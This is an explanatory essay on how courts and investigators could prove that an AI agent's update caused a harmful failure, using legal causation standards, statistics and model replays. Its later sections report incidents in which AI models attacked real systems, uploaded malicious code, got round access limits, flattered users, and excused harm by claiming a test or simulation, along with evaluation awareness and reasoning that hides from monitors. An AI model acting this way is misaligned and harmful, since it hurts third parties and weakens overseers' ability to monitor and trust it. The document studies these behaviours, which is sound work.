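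*Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) revised or replaced all the earlier guides. The new epidemiology guide keeps much of the old text, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on the blog of Nathan Schachtman, a litigator and fierce critic of claimants' experts. As an improvement, the guide now warns that a 95% confidence interval does not have a 95% chance of containing the true value, but Tortini points out that its glossary still gets this wrong.

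British judges argued over the rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello, an office worker at a factory that made steel drums, had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The trial judge found that asbestos in the factory had added 18% to the risk she already faced from the general air, which gives an excess fraction of about 15%. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith wrote that a claimant whose disease had several possible causes could succeed by showing that the defendant's wrong had at least doubled the risk. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2022) points out that she probably meant *more* than doubled, since a risk that exactly doubles leaves the two explanations equally likely.

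Costello's daughter won in the Supreme Court anyway, under a special rule for mesothelioma that requires only a material increase in risk. Lord Rodger told the lower courts not to follow Smith's guidance. But other justices disagreed with him and the court did not need to settle the point, so lawyers still rely on the test. In a 2021 case about multiple sclerosis, the Ministry of Defence argued that the claim must fail as a matter of law unless the claimant's exposure had more than doubled his risk.

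### Why the excess fraction is only a minimum

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 2000 that courts were mistaking the excess fraction for the probability of causation, the chance that an exposed person who was harmed would have escaped harm without the exposure. A comparison of two rates reveals only the *net* change in failures. Retraining a model can cure some faults while introducing others, and each fault it cures hides a new one in the totals. The retailer's developer would see 5 failures per 100,000 tasks in all of these situations:

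| Old failures that the update cured | New failures it introduced | Total after the update | Share caused by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 1 of 2 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Timing can hide causation too. Suppose the rate of a disease rises by 10% with each year of age, and a chemical makes everyone who would have developed it do so a year early. At any given age, exposed people will then have the disease at 1.1 times the normal rate, so the excess fraction is 9%. Yet the chemical harmed every exposed person who fell ill, by costing them a year of health. (A court would award less for a year's acceleration than for a disease that would never have come.)

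Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, who work on the mathematics of causal reasoning, worked out the exact limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). Let *p*₁ be the failure rate on the updated version and *p*₀ the rate on the old one. If there is no confounding, the probability of causation is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or 1 if that is greater than 1. The lower limit is the excess fraction again. The upper limit is 1 whenever failures are rare, because the old version would have handled 99,998 tasks in 100,000 correctly, and those could easily include all 5 that the new version got wrong. With a rise from 2 to 5, the update therefore has between a 60% and a 100% chance of being the cause. With a rise from 2 to 3 the range is 33% to 100%, so a relative risk of 1.5 does not show that the update was probably harmless.

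To get a single figure, one has to assume that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The probability of causation then equals the excess fraction. The assumption is reasonable for many poisons, but harder to defend for a retrained model.

The range is wide because nobody knows whether the two versions fail on the same tasks. If certain malformed records cause any version to fail, the new version will also fail on most tasks that the old one fails on, and the true figure is near the minimum. If failures depend on the random sampling of words, the old version would almost certainly have completed the retailer's task, and the figure is close to 100%. But in the second case, the figure would be close to 100% even if both versions failed equally often, so an update that didn't raise the failure rate would be a but-for cause of almost every failure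 that followed it. A court would be unlikely to hold a developer liable on that basis, so a claimant would probably also have to prove that the update increased the risk.

Confounding can lower the minimum. Suppose that half of all tasks ran on each version, and that customers with messier databases updated first. A randomised trial shows that if every task had run on the old version, 3 in 100,000 would have failed. Customers who stayed on the old version had 2 failures per 100,000, so those who switched would have had 4 on the old version, since the average is 3. They actually had 5. The net increase from the update was therefore one of those five failures, which lowers the minimum from 60% to 20%.

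Combining trial data with records of ordinary use can also raise the minimum, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit. In the trial, 16 patients in 1,000 die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, a relative risk of only 1.14. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who refuse it. The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 in 1,000 of all patients would die. The refusers are half of the patients and die at twice that rate, so they account for all of those deaths. This means that nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so the drug caused every death among them. A developer that randomises the rollout of an update and also keeps usage logs would have both kinds of data.

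Defendants have a reply to Greenland and Robins. Tortini calls Greenland's objections potentially true but speculative, and stresses that the burden of proof stays with the claimant. If serious evidence shows that some people are at much higher risk than others, researchers can study them separately. This seems right. A retailer that can prove only a range of 33% to 100% has not shown that the update was more likely than not the cause, and should lose if it has no other evidence. But that is no reason for a judge to refuse to hear its other evidence. The American Public Health Association complained in 2004 that courts were demanding a twofold risk from any study offered as evidence of causation. Tortini's *Bias Everywhere* (2026) concedes that a small relative risk can often establish general causation, but does not concede the point for the individual case.

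### Getting an expert past the judge

A claimant normally needs an expert to explain these figures to a jury, and under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence the judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another guide in the judges' handbook, sets out the requirements. The expert must be qualified, be able to help the jury, have enough facts, use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the case. If the other side objects, the party calling the expert must show that each disputed requirement is more likely than not met. If the judge excludes the claimant's only expert on causation, the defendant can usually win without a trial.

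Federal judges once asked mainly whether scientists generally accepted a method. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested considering whether the method had been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produced errors, what standards governed its use and how widely scientists accepted it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs for an electrician's lung cancer, relying partly on a study of infant mice that had developed a different cancer. The Court found the "analytical gap" between such studies and the experts' conclusion too large.

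*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the closest of these cases to the retailer's, extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from engineers and other technical experts. An expert wanted to testify that a defect had made a tyre explode. He had inferred the defect by ruling out misuse with his own four-part test, which no other tyre expert appeared to use, and he had discounted signs of improper inflation that the test picked up. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. An engineer who examined the retailer's logs and testified that "nothing else could explain it" would be open to the same challenge.

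In 2023 the rule-makers amended Rule 702 because many judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury. The amendment also requires an expert's opinion to stay within what the method can support. An expert whose data support "at least 60%, if the retailer's task was typical" should therefore not testify that the update *did* cause the loss. A judge still cannot exclude an expert just for reaching a conclusion the judge disagrees with. In one case the National Academies describe, an appeals court reinstated a fire investigator's testimony because the trial judge had weighed his theory against the eyewitness accounts, which is the jury's job.

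The retailer might be tempted to rely on timing or on reports of similar incidents, but courts in medical cases have rejected expert testimony based on little else. A man with no known history of kidney trouble suffered kidney failure after a month on ibuprofen, but the court did not let his experts testify because they had little to go on besides the timing. Another expert was rejected because he relied only on reports of other people who had become ill after breathing similar fumes, which is much like collecting complaints from the developer's other customers. Both kinds of evidence can still help support a conclusion that also rests on stronger evidence. An appeals court allowed a doctor to blame collagen injections for a patient's lupus. He relied partly on the lupus having begun soon after the injections, but he also had studies showing that the injections led the body to produce the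 antibodies typical of lupus.

An expert doesn't always need one decisive study. In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), an appeals court accepted an expert who had combined several bodies of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. After considering rival explanations, he argued that all the evidence was best explained by benzene causing a rare leukaemia. The court thought this method particularly appropriate for a disease too rare for large studies, and the same could be said of a rare failure in a model that is only a few weeks old. But someone can usually rerun a model and count its errors, so a judge may have little patience with an expert who has not tried.

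### Ruling out the other causes

Medical experts usually apply group evidence to an individual patient by a method American lawyers call *differential etiology*. The expert confirms the diagnosis, shows that the suspected substance can cause the disease, and then tries to rule out the patient's other possible causes. Sanders and colleagues note that lawyers invented the method. They complain that courts often treat it as logical deduction when it is a matter of probability.

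Ruling out another possible cause lowers the background risk. Suppose that half of the old version's failures came from corrupted import files, and we know from the logs that the retailer's files were sound. The background rate then falls to 1 failure per 100,000, while the update still adds 3, so the minimum probability that the update was to blame rises from 60% to 75%. If the update had raised the rate only from 2 to 3, the minimum would rise from 33% to 50%, still just short of what the retailer needs. This assumes that the update adds as many failures when the files are sound as when they are corrupted.

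The method can take a claim past the threshold when the relative risk is below 2. Laleng and Feeny imagine a healthy woman of 30 who gets a blood clot just after flying home from Bangkok. Her insurer refuses to pay because her policy excludes clots caused by long flights. They use a relative risk of 1.7, which means that only 41% of clots after such flights are beyond the number expected without flying. But she has none of the usual risk factors. If those factors account for 40% of the clots in people who haven't flown, the flight's share in her case rises to 54%.

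Ruling out *known* causes raises the probability only slightly when most of the background failures are unexplained. If a fifth of the old version's failures had identifiable causes, ruling those out would raise the retailer's 60% only to 65%. Doctors call a disease with no known cause idiopathic, and a large part of a language model's background failures may have no known cause either.

It also makes no sense to rule out a cause that worked together with the suspected one. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and heavy asbestos exposure by about 5. On one estimate, the two together multiply it by about 50. In people with both exposures, removing the asbestos would cut the risk from 50 to 10 and prevent 80% of the cancers, while removing the smoking would cut it to 5 and prevent 90%. The percentages add up to 170% because many of these cancers needed both causes. Similarly,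 the update and the employee's rewording may have caused harm only in combination, so proving that the rewording was a cause would not rule out the update.

For some harms, there are almost no other causes to rule out. Asbestosis, by definition, comes only from asbestos, and lawyers call it a *signature disease*. The retailer could argue that the loss of 40,000 records was similar, since the old version never deleted more than a few at a time. This may be its best argument, and it changes the relevant rate from that of all wrongful deletions to that of mass deletions. But a short clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the old version had performed 300,000 tasks without a mass deletion, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100,000. The old version had also never run with the new instructions.

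Courts tend to reject these opinions when the expert has skipped the obvious alternatives. In one case, a man fell ill after helping to clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The court excluded his medical expert's opinion because the doctor had not explained how he ruled out other causes and could not say how much oil or dispersant the man had encountered. An untested alternative can also hurt a claimant at trial. Tortini cites an August 2025 case in which an Illinois jury found for the manufacturer of the heartburn drug Zantac. The claimant, who had colorectal cancer, had not taken a test for a genetic mutation. The retailer would be in a similar position if it sued without trying the updated agent with its original instructions.

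### The proof paradox

Many lawyers and philosophers think the retailer should still lose if its only evidence is the 60% figure, and two examples show why.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, yet it seems outrageous to hold him liable. A second example, the Blue Bus case, is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus had forced a driver off a street in Massachusetts at night, and she could show only that the defendant was the one company licensed to run buses there. The court held that this was not enough. In the version that law professors discuss, one company runs 80% of the buses in town, and the injured person has no other evidence about whose bus it was. An eyewitness who is right 80% of the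 time would normally get such a case to a jury, although the chance of error looks the same, and this puzzle is called the proof paradox.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that an eyewitness report differs from a traffic statistic because it is causally connected to the fact in dispute. A witness who reports a blue bus normally does so because the bus was blue, whereas the company's share of the traffic has no such connection to this accident. A verdict based on that share could be correct only by luck, and Thomson thought a court should have something closer to a guarantee before it makes anyone pay.

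David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the defendant not done what the claimant alleges. The eyewitness would probably not have reported a blue bus if the bus had been red, but the blue company's market share would have been 80% either way. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. If the rodeo can collect from any spectator based on the head count, buying a ticket doesn't protect a person from being sued, so the rule gives nobody a reason to buy one.

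Critics reply that both accounts make courts less accurate. A judge who accepts a witness who is right 70% of the time but refuses a statistic that is right 95% of the time will decide more cases wrongly. Others think the examples are convincing largely because evidence is missing. Rodeo organisers could have issued tickets, and a claimant who brings only a percentage may be hiding evidence that would hurt the claim. On this view, courts should penalise the failure to investigate but needn't object to statistics as such.

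A bare failure rate fails both tests. The developer's figure of 5 in 100,000 comes from other customers' tasks and has no causal connection to what happened in the retailer's database. It would also have been practically the same if the retailer's loss had been one of the 2 failures that would have happened anyway. But the argument from incentives supports using the rate. A spectator can't change the head count by paying, whereas a developer can lower its model's failure rate by testing more carefully, and would have good reason to do so if it had to pay when an update more than doubled that rate. It was also unclear whose bus caused the accident, but there is no doubt about whose model deleted the records, so the statistic is needed only to establish whether the failure was one of the extra ones caused by the update.

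For these reasons a failure rate is better evidence than the Blue Bus company's market share, and courts that accept a relative risk above 2 in drug cases already rely on evidence of this kind. A threshold of 2 would still be crude, because the developer would pay for every failure at a relative risk of 2.5, though it may have caused only 60% of them, and for none at 1.5. Awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation would address this, but most American courts have resisted doing so. A retailer that has its own logs and could test the agent on its own task would be unwise to rely on the rate alone, because a court may well ask why it didn't use the logs or run the test.

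### When statistics convict the innocent

Two criminal cases show how badly a court can err when a number seems to rule out coincidence. In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of a single cot death in an affluent, non-smoking household.

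That multiplication is valid only if the two deaths were independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby to an unknown cause is more likely than others to lose a second. The jury could also have misread the figure by committing the *prosecutor's fallacy*, confusing the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders of babies by their mother, and the jury needed to know which was rarer. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about nine to one. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in the younger boy. The judges added that the statistics alone would probably have been enough reason to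 quash them.

People can easily commit the same fallacy with an AI agent, by arguing that because a sound version fails in only 2 tasks in 100,000, a version that has failed has only a 2 in 100,000 chance of being sound. Suppose that 1 version in 100 has a fault that raises the failure rate to 5 in 100,000, and the other 99 are sound. If each version runs the same number of tasks, the sound versions together produce about 40 times as many failures as the faulty one. A single failure therefore raises the chance that a version is faulty only from 1% to about 2.5%.

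In the Netherlands, the nurse Lucia de Berk received a life sentence in 2003 for murdering patients. A statistician had told the court that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many deaths and resuscitations was 1 in 342 million. He got this figure partly by multiplying together the probabilities from three wards. This method makes anyone who works on enough wards look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary result of 1 in 2 on each of ten wards would get a combined figure of about 1 in 1,000. The data were also biased, because hospital staff looked hardest for suspicious incidents on de Berk's shifts and sometimes judged an incident suspicious because she was there. Richard Gill and other statisticians corrected the data, allowed for ordinary differences between nurses, and got a figure of about 1 in 25. A Dutch court acquitted her in 2010.

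The Royal Statistical Society drew on such cases in *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?*, its 2022 guidance on suspected misconduct by medical staff. The Society advises investigators to bring in statisticians early, to consider innocent explanations for a cluster of deaths, and to ask how probable the evidence is both if the suspect is innocent and if the suspect is guilty. It also advises that the people who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty.

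In the retailer's case, an engineer has to go through thousands of deletions and decide which were wrongful. Many will be borderline, such as an account that had been dormant for 11 months under a rule that required 12. If the engineer already suspects the update and can see which version of the agent made each deletion, they will tend to count the updated version's borderline deletions as wrongful, and these may account for the whole of a rise from 2 failures to 5. The developer should remove the version numbers from the logs before anyone starts counting.

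## What can investigators learn by running the model again?

An AI model is a file of weights, so anyone who has kept the file can put the same model into the same recorded situation thousands of times. Investigators can't do this with a patient harmed by a drug or a car wrecked in a crash. The failure rate of 5 in 100,000 came from other customers' tasks, but a replay measures how often the agent deletes active records when it has the retailer's own instructions and data. The result is still a statistic, but it is about this task, and it would probably have been different if the suspected cause had been harmless.

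### Rebuilding the day of the deletion

Investigators first have to preserve everything that could have affected the agent's output. For the retailer, this means the exact version of the model, the standing instructions, the tables and files that the agent read, the results of every command, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They should also record which software and chips ran the model, because the same weights can produce different text on different servers.

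Investigators next try to reproduce the failure, but a single rerun is almost useless because the same input can produce different outputs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) asked a language model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. When He rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. Most agents run with the randomness on, so their behaviour varies far more.

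Suppose 42 of 1,000 replays end in a mass deletion of active records. An engineer who stopped after 20 replays would have a 42% chance of seeing no deletions, and might report being unable to reproduce the failure.

The third step is to change one factor. Suppose the employee's rewording added a sentence telling the agent to clear out anything that looks unused. The investigators remove that sentence, change nothing else and run another 1,000 replays. Three of them end in a mass deletion. Confounding can't explain the difference between the two sets of replays, because both sets use the same database and model, and the investigators decided which runs included the sentence.

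The sentence therefore raised the failure rate from 0.3% to 4.2%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. By the bounds formula, the probability that it caused the retailer's loss is at least

(0.042 − 0.003) / 0.042 = 0.93.

This 93% is imprecise because it rests on only three failures. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 4 to 45, which puts the minimum between 77% and 98%. Even 77% is well above what a civil court requires, provided the replays were faithful to the original.

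*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to rerun the original job with the same random numbers and only the sentence removed. This can't establish with certainty what would have happened in that run. There are several ways to turn random numbers into words with the same probabilities, and they can give different answers for a single run, so courts would be better off with the rate across many runs.

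### Two causes, and no verdict on fault

The investigators have so far tested only the sentence. If the developer still has the old version, they can test the update as well:

| Mass deletions in 1,000 replays | With the added sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Updated version | 42 | 3 |
| Old version | 2 | 1 |

On these figures, removing the sentence would have prevented at least 93% of the failures, and going back to the old version would have prevented at least 95%. Neither the sentence nor the update did much harm alone. The developer could truthfully publish only the top row and blame the retailer's employee, and the retailer could truthfully publish only the left-hand column and blame the update. Both sides should therefore agree on the comparisons before anyone runs them. This also guards against searching for a significant result until one turns up by chance, since someone who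 tries 20 edits that have no effect can expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level.

The full table still doesn't show who was at fault. Perhaps writing such a loose sentence was careless, or perhaps a sound agent would have asked before treating it as permission to delete 40,000 active customers. A third experiment, in which a person has to approve each bulk deletion, might reduce the failures to zero and again suggest that the retailer was at fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing a graph of the causal links among people, companies and AI systems, then using features of the system to apportion blame. For example, they would treat an AI's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A replay can supply the links in such a graph, but someone still has to decide what care each party owed.

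### When nothing goes wrong in 1,000 runs

If the investigators see no deletions in 1,000 replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate consistent with a clean record is three divided by the number of runs. The investigators would need about 300,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, and more to compare two versions.

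Investigators can estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer replays by splitting the task into stages. Physicists devised this method around 1950 to simulate the few particles that get through a radiation shield. Suppose the agent misreads an export file in 1 run out of 100, drafts a bulk deletion in 1 out of 100 of those runs, and carries out 1 in 10 of the drafts. Multiplying these rates shows that 1 run in 100,000 ends in a deletion this way, and a few thousand replays from the start of each stage are enough to estimate all three. The investigators need varied starting points for each stage, though, because a single misread file may be unusually likely to lead to a deletion.

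### Replays of real incidents

Anthropic ran replays of this kind on incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. In September 2026, it reported on four cases in which models doing hacking exercises had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The researchers cut the recorded transcripts at chosen points, edited them and had the model continue from there. In the longer runs, another AI model supplied simulated results for its commands. An AI grader then counted how often the model still took the harmful action.

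Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. The model might not have recognised that the company was real, or it might have treated the attack as authorised. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the figure was 67%. It fell to 23% when they added a banner saying that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. The researchers could therefore tell, without looking inside the model, that its behaviour depended far more on signs that the attack was unauthorised than on signs that the company was real.

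The effect of an edit also depends on where it appears in the transcript. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library during an exercise. In replays without a reminder of the exercise's limits, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when it took one more turn after the reminder, and in 40% when it took three. So if the retailer's lawyers show that a warning just before the deletion would have prevented it, they still have not shown that the same warning in the morning's instructions would have worked.

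A third model showed apparent good judgement by breaking off its attack after it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. An incident log records one of many possible outcomes, and that outcome may be unusual. The researchers also inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning. Text stating that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%, but neutral text also raised it, to 14%. Investigators who edit a prompt therefore need a control, such as removing an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

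Investigators can also run the whole task again with different models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of them were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves 1 among the other models' 79. Mythos 5's runs were therefore about 16 times as likely to include such actions, so the choice of model clearly mattered. AISI's decision to give every agent live internet access also mattered, but comparing the models can't show how much, because they all had it.

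### Where replays break down

Investigators need records to replay a run, and an agent with permission to delete customer data may also be able to delete logs. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning, and argues that the systems that record it need to be protected as critical security infrastructure. Even complete logs help only if investigators find the relevant ones. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million. The retailer has its own logs, but it may be able to get the developer's records only if the law requires the developer to disclose them.

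Investigators also need someone to have kept the version of the model they want to rerun. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and they withdraw old versions as they release new ones. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. This makes later replays possible, but it doesn't entitle customers to run the preserved models.

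Agents act on live systems that nobody can reset. The retailer would need a copy of its database as it stood that morning, but it recovered only part of the data from backups. If the missing part included the malformed records that set off the deletion, the replays would not reproduce it, and investigators would wrongly clear both the update and the instructions. Simulated websites can also mislead investigators. Anthropic warns that its simulated responses may have led to unrepresentative behaviour, and that replays started partway through a transcript may inherit bad behaviour from the earlier part.

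The most awkward problem is that a model may suspect the replay is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trial in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion could make the failure rate too low, if the model behaves better when it expects scrutiny, but it could also make the rate too high. In Anthropic's simulations, every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm also included a statement that at least part of the situation was fake, and the model used this as an excuse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better in such tests. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated.

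Comparing two sets of replays removes some of this error, because a suspicion of being tested that is equally common in both should affect both. The comparison won't help if the edit itself makes the transcript look artificial. Investigators can at least count how often the model's output mentions a test in each set, though the suspicion may not appear in the output.

### Asking the model, or looking inside it

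The easiest explanation to obtain is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The retailer's log might contain a clear motive for every command. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how complete such reasoning is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

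Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for models it had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

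In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and a failure of operational security. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

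One experiment explains the change of mind. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled them as real in about 1% of its actions. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that the operators would not read the reply (27% of replies, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). AISI's investigators found something similar in simulated versions of their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

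Still, Anthropic's researchers trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than replays or interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience reading the model's own words. That may be sensible for getting a general picture of an incident. But replays seem better for finding out whether one instruction caused one deletion, because comparing runs doesn't depend on the model giving an honest account of itself.

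The interpretability evidence from the same investigation was weaker. Anthropic applied its tool for turning activations into sentences to the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This fits the suspicion that the model's statements did not match its internal state, but Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Some descriptions that seem incriminating, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only summarise the text the model was writing at the time. These limits, and the poor results that Karvonen and colleagues got from similar tools, suggest using such tools to choose which replays to run and relying on the replays for proof.

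### Tracing a behaviour to its training

A replay can show that the updated version was more dangerous without showing which of the developer's decisions made it so. To find that out, researchers look for the training data behind a behaviour. Some methods estimate how much each document affected a given output by approximating what would have happened if the developer had trained without it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tried one such method on a corpus of 160 billion tokens in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining*. The documents with the most influence on a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact, and a keyword search was better at finding those that did. A document in the training data that recommends deleting old records might therefore look like the cause of a deletion but have had little effect on it.

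Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These excuses became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if training had been rewarding them.

The researchers learned more from an experiment in which they took a half-trained copy of the model and continued its training with a wider range of exercises that teach a model to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had tried early versions of such exercises on Mythos 5 and dropped them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls dropping them a mistake that likely contributed to the model's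 misbehaviour. A claimant in negligence needs this kind of evidence because it connects a decision by the company to a disposition of the model. Only the developer could have produced it, since nobody else had the half-trained copy.

### Which agent in a group failed?

Many companies now divide a job among several agents. Suppose the retailer had used one agent to plan the clean-up, a second to match duplicate entries and a third to issue the commands. The third agent deleted the records, but it may have been following a bad list from the second.

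In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved step identification by having the model work out what would have happened if a suspect step had gone differently. This method found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from hand-designed systems.

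Today's models would probably read the logs better, but that would not fix the problem with the definition. When outcomes are partly random, correcting a step changes the chance of failure rather than guaranteeing success. Several steps may also qualify, and choosing the earliest is only a convention. If the planner's vague request and the matcher's bad list were both necessary for the deletion, a court would treat both as but-for causes. *AgenTracer* (2025) gets closer to the underlying question by replaying failed jobs with individual steps corrected, then uses the results to train a model that identifies the source of a failure. For a single expensive incident, investigators could run the replays without training a model.

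### What developers have found out about their own failures

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), relied on users' complaints, a review of its tests and a list of what had changed in training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

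Withdrawing the update gave strong evidence that something in it was responsible, but did not show which part. OpenAI said only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the behaviour. To measure each change's contribution, it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) reached firmer conclusions because the faults were in ordinary software. Users had been complaining since August that Claude's answers had got worse, and engineers found three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, and in its worst hour affected 16% of requests to one model. Another made the model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the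 chips, and sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

The engineers worked from user reports, traffic records and the dates of software changes, and reproduced the compiler bug in isolation. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected one model but could say only that it might have affected two others. The weights were sound, so anyone who had replayed a bad conversation on unaffected servers would have found nothing wrong. If the retailer's investigators can't reproduce the deletion, they should ask what the agent was running on that day before they conclude that it was bad luck.

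Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases that staff observed during testing and everyday use of Claude inside the company. It sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. The groups describe what Claude did, not what led it to do so. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations and some of the detail, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot rebuild the cases to test an explanation. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)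 reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but any replays will now have to run on simulated websites.

### Failures that happen in the same week

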